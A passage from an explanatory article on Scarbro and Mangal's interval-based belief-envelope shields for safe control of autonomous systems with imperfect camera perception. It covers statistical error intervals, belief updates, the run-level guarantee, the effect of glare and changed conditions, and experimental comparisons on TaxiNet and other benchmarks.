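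*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) points out that robust planning methods assume the ranges are known beforehand. Scarbro and Mangal compute them from data. Engineers collect n images from state s and count how many of them, k, the network reads as o. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* then contains every probability that the count does not make implausible. Its upper limit is the probability at which k or fewer such readings would occur with a chance of only α/2, and its lower limit is the probability at which k or more would occur with that chance. If k is 0, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is

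1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

With 100 images and α = 0.05, this is 3.6%. Some other intervals, such as Wilson's, are narrower, but they can miss the true rate too often when it is close to 0 or 1, as it is for rare errors.

The guarantee needs all the intervals to be correct at once. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances of being wrong. Scarbro and Mangal's model of TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 possible readings, so it has 256 intervals. For 95% confidence in all of them, each can have an α of only about 0.0002, which raises the upper limit after 100 images without an error from 3.6% to 8.8%.

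It is unclear whether the α of 0.05 in the paper's experiments applies to each interval or to all of them together. If it applies to each interval, the α values for 256 intervals sum to 12.8, and the calculation gives no confidence that the whole model is correct.

### Updating a range of beliefs

The shield updates a single belief in three steps. It first uses the model of motion to predict the probability of each state after the agent's action. It then multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability that the state would produce the new reading. Finally, it divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1.

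Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states and no movement between them. It fits an aircraft that holds its course at (2, 0) or (1, 0) on the taxiway with reliable steering, where left is safe in the first state and fatal in the second. At the start, the probability of (2, 0) lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The camera system has these ranges:

| True state | Reads position 2 | Reads position 1 | Position 2, after tightening |
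|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| (1, 0) | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

The last column relies on each row adding up to 1. At (2, 0), for instance, the system reads position 1 at most 30% of the time, so it reads position 2 at least 70% of the time.

Now the system reports position 2. If b is the earlier probability of (2, 0), and w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities that (2, 0) and (1, 0) produce this reading, the new probability of (2, 0) is

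b′ = b·w₁ / (b·w₁ + (1 − b)·w₂).

This is lowest when b and w₁ are as low as possible and w₂ is as high as possible:

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538.

The opposite choices give 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871. The range of 0.4 to 0.6 therefore becomes 0.538 to 0.871.

The shield allows an action if its lowest probability of being acceptable is at least a threshold β. Turning left is acceptable only at (2, 0), so its lowest probability is 0.538. A shield with β = 0.5 allows the turn, and one with β = 0.6 blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would calculate 0.727 and allow the turn at either threshold. If the aircraft holds its course and the camera system reports position 2 again, the lowest probability rises to 0.671, which is high enough to allow the turn with β = 0.6 as well.

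### A box around the possible beliefs

With two states, the possible beliefs form a line segment with two ends, but with more states the set can have many corners. Each update can turn every corner into several new ones, because the worst choice within the ranges may differ from state to state, so the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of updates. The division at the end of each update can also give the set a curved or dented shape that is hard to store.

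Scarbro and Mangal therefore replace the exact set with a simpler one that contains it, which they call a *belief envelope*. In their experiments, the envelope is a box that records only the lowest and highest probability of each state. For each state, one calculation finds the new upper limit and another the new lower limit.

Each calculation is a *linear program*, which finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. Computers solve these reliably, but two parts of the belief update do not fit the format:

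- The product of a state's predicted probability y and its reading probability w, when both can vary. The shield replaces the exact product with four linear inequalities, called a McCormick envelope, that every possible product satisfies. If y lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and w between 0.7 and 0.9, then at y = 0.5 and w = 0.8 the inequalities allow any value from 0.39 to 0.41, while the true product is 0.40.
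- The division by the sum. A change of variables, the Charnes–Cooper transformation, turns the ratio into a weighted sum without changing the answer.

A final linear program finds the belief in the box under which the agent's action is least likely to be acceptable, and the shield compares this probability with β. The box contains every belief in the exact set, so using it can block a safe action but cannot let through one that the exact calculation would block.

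The box also makes the shield somewhat more cautious, because it limits each state's probability separately and loses the connections between states. Suppose only two beliefs are possible. One gives 80% to (2, 0) and 20% to (1, 0), and the other gives 80% to (3, 0) and 20% to (2, −1). Left is safe with probability 80% under both. But the box only limits (1, 0) and (2, −1) to at most 20% each, so it also contains a belief that gives 20% to both. The shield therefore calculates that left is safe with a probability of only 60%.

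Scarbro and Mangal measured this effect on TaxiNet by comparing the box with a large random sample of the possible beliefs. The worst case in the box averaged about 0.05 below the worst case in the sample. However, half of the 200 runs contained at least one decision where the difference was 0.36 or more, enough to block an action that was acceptable under all the sampled beliefs. A sample can miss the worst belief, so part of the difference may be justified caution.

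### A guarantee for the whole run

The shield decides whether an action is acceptable by consulting a perfect-perception shield. For their theorem, Scarbro and Mangal build one from a *probabilistically controlled invariant set*, a set C of safe states in which a suitable policy can keep the system for a given number of steps with at least a given probability. The perfect-perception shield allows an action if the next state is in C with probability at least γ. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

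If the true error rates lie within their intervals, every action the shield allows is acceptable in the true state with probability at least β. An acceptable action keeps the system in C with probability at least γ. The system therefore stays in C at each step with probability at least βγ, and over H steps with probability at least

(βγ)^H.

The intervals are all correct with a chosen confidence, which Scarbro and Mangal call λ, although the earlier shields used λ for a limit on risk. The full guarantee is that, with confidence λ over the collection of the images, a system that starts in C stays there for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H.

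This result covers a whole run of an agent with imperfect perception, and the conformal shield has no such result. But with β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20, the guaranteed probability is only 36%. On the failing version of the taxiway, let C contain the 13 states other than (1, −1) and (5, +1). At (4, +1) the best command keeps the aircraft in C with probability 0.9, so γ can be at most 0.9 if the perfect-perception shield is to allow any command there. With γ = 0.9, the bound falls to 4%. Even with γ = 1, a 95% guarantee over 20 steps would require a β of about 0.997, and the highest value in the experiments is 0.95.

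The bound multiplies the same worst-case probability over every step, so real systems should do much better. With β = 0.90, it guarantees no more than a 12% chance of avoiding failure over 20 steps, while 74.5% of the TaxiNet runs at that threshold ended without a failure.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid on the taxiway because an aircraft that leaves C can never return. If it could return, the belief would also include runs that had left C and come back. A 5% risk at each step could then affect a different 5% of runs each time, and after 20 steps every run could have left C at least once. The guarantee also requires an allowed action at every step, so it does not cover what happens after the agent reaches a point where no action is allowed.

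### Persistent errors and changed conditions

Because the error rates are estimated separately for each state, they remain valid when a new policy visits different states. The rates may also change from step to step, as long as they stay within their intervals. But the model assumes that each reading depends only on the current state. If errors depend on one another, the model covers them only when the chance of the next error stays within its interval whatever the camera system reported before.

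Glare violates this condition. The camera system in the earlier example misreads (1, 0) as (2, 0) in 2% of images, with an upper limit of 3.1% after 1,000 images, and always reads (2, 0) correctly. Suppose an aircraft starts at (1, 0) with probability 90% and at (2, 0) with probability 10%, and holds its course while the camera system keeps outputting position 2. The table shows the probability that the aircraft is at (1, 0), where going left is fatal.

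| Readings of position 2 | Shield's upper limit | True value, independent errors | True value, glare throughout 2% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.007% | 15% |

With β = 0.95, the shield correctly blocks the left turn after the first reading. After the second, it allows the turn, although under glare the second reading adds no information and the risk is still 15%. This happens even though the interval contains the average error rate of 2%. Memory usually helps the shield, but here it leads the shield to underestimate the risk, because the shield counts the same error as new evidence at every step.

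Engineers can correct this by making glare part of the state, so that (1, 0) with glare and (1, 0) without it have separate error rates. The shield's beliefs then include the possibility of glare. This requires labelled images with glare and doubles the number of states. The probability that glare appears also becomes part of the model of motion, which engineers must know exactly for the method to work.

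Changed conditions cause a similar problem. With 1,000 images from an equal mixture of Watson and colleagues' bright and dark conditions, a 95% interval for TaxiNet's heading accuracy would run from about 70% to 75%. The accuracy is 91% on bright images and 54% on dark ones, so the interval would be wrong for both. Collecting more images of the same mixture would only make it narrower. A range from 54% to 91% would cover both conditions, but the shield would then block more actions in bright conditions.

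The data put no limit on the error rate in conditions that nobody has photographed. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* proposes combining interval models of perception with checks before and during operation, so that engineers can check whether their model still fits. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* starts with a given policy and calculates how far the observation probabilities may deviate from their assumed values. Both approaches can help engineers decide when to stop relying on old images, although neither makes those images representative of new conditions.

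### Five shields on four problems

Scarbro and Mangal tested the method on four problems. TaxiNet uses the real network's recorded errors, and its runs last 20 steps. Obstacle has 50 states but only three possible readings, and its runs last 25 steps. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole for 15 steps. This problem has 82 states and 82 possible readings, and the researchers deliberately made perception worse. Their version of Refuel hides the variables that show whether a collision or an empty tank is near, and its runs last 30 steps.

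They compared five shields:

- The *envelope shield* is the one described above.
- The *single-belief shield* tracks one belief, based on point estimates of the error rates.
- The *sampling shield* tracks 500 possible beliefs and tries 100 sets of error rates at each step. It can miss the worst belief, so the theorem doesn't cover it.
- The *observation shield* uses only the latest reading.
- The *belief-support shield* of Carr and colleagues protects every state with a probability above zero.

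The controller was a deep Q-network that received the last ten readings and actions. It trained without a shield, usually for 500 episodes. It earned 0.1 points for each step it survived and 10 for finishing, and lost 10 for failing. When a shield rejected the network's choice, the program executed a random allowed action. The experiments therefore show the effect of adding a shield to a trained agent, not how an agent would learn with one.

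The researchers ran each shield 200 times per condition and, for shields with a threshold β, tried nine values from 0.5 to 0.95. A run counts as failing if it reaches a failure state, stuck if the shield blocks every action, and safe otherwise. The next table uses the threshold with the fewest failures for each shield. Each cell gives the percentage of failing runs, then the percentage of stuck runs. A dash means the shield was too slow or too large to compute.

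| Problem | Envelope | Single belief | Sampling | Observation | Belief support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 25.5 / 21.5 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 91.5 | 9 / 91 |
| Obstacle | 5.5 / 80.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 1 / 99 | 1 / 99 |
| CartPole | – | 1.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 |
| Refuel | – | 0 / 84 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 97.5 | – |

On TaxiNet and Obstacle, the envelope shield had fewer failures than the single-belief shield but more stuck runs. The observation and belief-support shields had the fewest failures there only because they stopped almost every run, and neither completed any at these settings. The belief-support shield found no winning support on TaxiNet because the network's errors leave so many states possible that no command is safe in all of them. On CartPole, where a single reading nearly identifies the state, the belief-support shield did as well as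 the others.

Even the envelope shield failed in a quarter of the TaxiNet runs. Scarbro and Mangal attribute this to the task's difficulty, since a shield cannot recover information that the camera system did not supply.

The paper gives no results for the controller without a shield, so readers cannot tell how many failures each shield prevented. The improvement Scarbro and Mangal claim is over other shields.

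### When the simpler shield is better

The ranking changes if the aim is to finish as many runs as possible. For each shield, the next table gives the percentages of safe, failing and stuck runs at the threshold that produced the most safe runs. The belief-support shield has no threshold.

| Problem | Envelope | Single belief | Sampling | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 53 / 25.5 / 21.5 | 63 / 36 / 1 | 60 / 39 / 1 | 36 / 64 / 0 |
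| Obstacle | 31 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 42 / 30 / 28 | 32.5 / 21.5 / 46 | 9.5 / 12.5 / 78 |
| CartPole | – | 98.5 / 1.5 / 0 | 99.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 98.5 / 1.5 / 0 |
| Refuel | – | 62 / 0.5 / 37.5 | 18.5 / 0.5 / 81 | 97 / 3 / 0 |

On TaxiNet, replacing the single-belief shield with the envelope shield prevents 10.5 failures per 100 runs but adds 20.5 stuck runs. This is worthwhile if a stuck run is less than about half as bad as a failure, as it would be for an aircraft that can stop and call for help. It would not be worthwhile for a drone that falls when it has no allowed action. On Refuel, 97% of runs with the observation shield finished, 3% failed and none got stuck.

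As with the conformal shield, some of the envelope shield's advantage comes from ending runs early. Among the TaxiNet runs that did not get stuck, 32% failed with the envelope shield and 36% with the single-belief shield, a difference that could be due to chance. A shield should stop a run that is about to fail, but these figures don't show how many of the stopped runs were in danger of failing.

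The advantage also varies between experiments. An earlier version of the paper reported 40% failing and 32% stuck for the envelope shield on TaxiNet, against 44% and 12% for the single-belief shield. In another test, Scarbro and Mangal varied α between 0.01 and 0.30. At β = 0.9 with unfavourable error rates, the envelope shield's best result was 27% failing and 19.5% stuck, while the single-belief shield's was 29.5% failing and 0.5% stuck. Changing β had a larger effect than changing α, so the threshold seems to matter more than the width of the intervals.

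### Tests with unfavourable error rates

The results in the two tables come from runs in which the program picked error rates at random from the intervals at each step. In a second, *adversarial* set of runs, it searched for the error rates that would cause the most failing or stuck runs and kept them fixed throughout.

At the settings with the fewest failures, 27% of the envelope shield's runs on TaxiNet then failed and 34.5% got stuck, compared with 37.5% and 14% for the single-belief shield. On Obstacle, the envelope shield's failures rose from 5.5% to 7.5%, while the single-belief shield's fell from 16% to 12%. Worst-case error rates could not have lowered the number of failing and stuck runs, so the search evidently did not find the worst case for every shield. The search was small, with at most ten rounds of ten candidates and only five runs to judge each candidate. Where possible,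 it also selected rates that were bad for the envelope shield, and the other shields were then tested at those same rates.

Both sets of runs draw the error rates from inside the intervals, so they assume the guarantee's main condition, that the intervals are right. Neither set tests how the shields perform when an error rate lies outside its interval or when errors persist because of glare.

### A comparison with the conformal shield

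The comparison with the conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues uses the same taxiing task and controller, but the perception errors come from their simulated camera. For each simulated image, the belief-based shields received the network's best estimate and the conformal shield received the prediction set. The table shows the random-rate runs, with each shield at the setting that gave it the fewest failures.

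| Shield | Failing | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Envelope, β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Sampling, β = 0.80 | 48% | 26% | 26% |

At 95% confidence, the conformal shield never got stuck, but 75% of its runs failed and 25% were safe. That was slightly more safe runs than the envelope shield achieved at any threshold, but fewer than the single-belief shield achieved. With adversarial error rates, the conformal shield's lowest failure rate was 15.5%, with 84% of runs stuck, and the envelope shield's was 39%, with 41% stuck.

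The conformal shield thus moved from almost always stopping to almost never stopping, though the test covered only three confidence levels. The belief-based shields offered more useful settings in between. Scarbro and Mangal suggest that this is because the conformal shield uses neither earlier readings nor the probabilities of the states. The single-belief shield uses both, without any intervals, and it finished the most runs, so the comparison is clearer evidence for tracking a belief than for the envelope.

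There is also less evidence here than in the main experiments. The paper reports 200 runs for each result, but its confidence intervals for the three belief-based shields match 100 runs. The test assumes that the prediction sets remain as reliable during operation as they were in calibration, so it doesn't show how a change in the agent's behaviour would affect the conformal shield.

### Computing time

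The envelope shield is far slower than the others because it solves its linear programs after every reading. The table shows the average time for one step on a server processor.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single belief | 0.0094 ms | 0.032 ms | 0.032 ms | about 0.2 ms |
| Sampling | 21 ms | 67 ms | 7 ms | 384 ms |
| Envelope | 83 ms | 643 ms | not practical | not feasible |

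An aircraft that takes ten pictures per second has 100 milliseconds for each decision. The envelope shield would just meet this limit on TaxiNet, which has 16 states, but far exceed it on Obstacle, which has 50. Adding states increases both the number of linear programs and the size of each one. A more precise taxiing model with 50 positions and 20 headings would have 1,000 states.

Scarbro and Mangal therefore recommend the envelope shield for small models or infrequent decisions where readings are ambiguous, and consider the single-belief shield the strongest of those that need little computation. The sampling shield runs on all four problems and came close to the envelope shield's failure rate on TaxiNet, but on Refuel it blocked nearly every action and took about 2,000 times as long as the single-belief shield.
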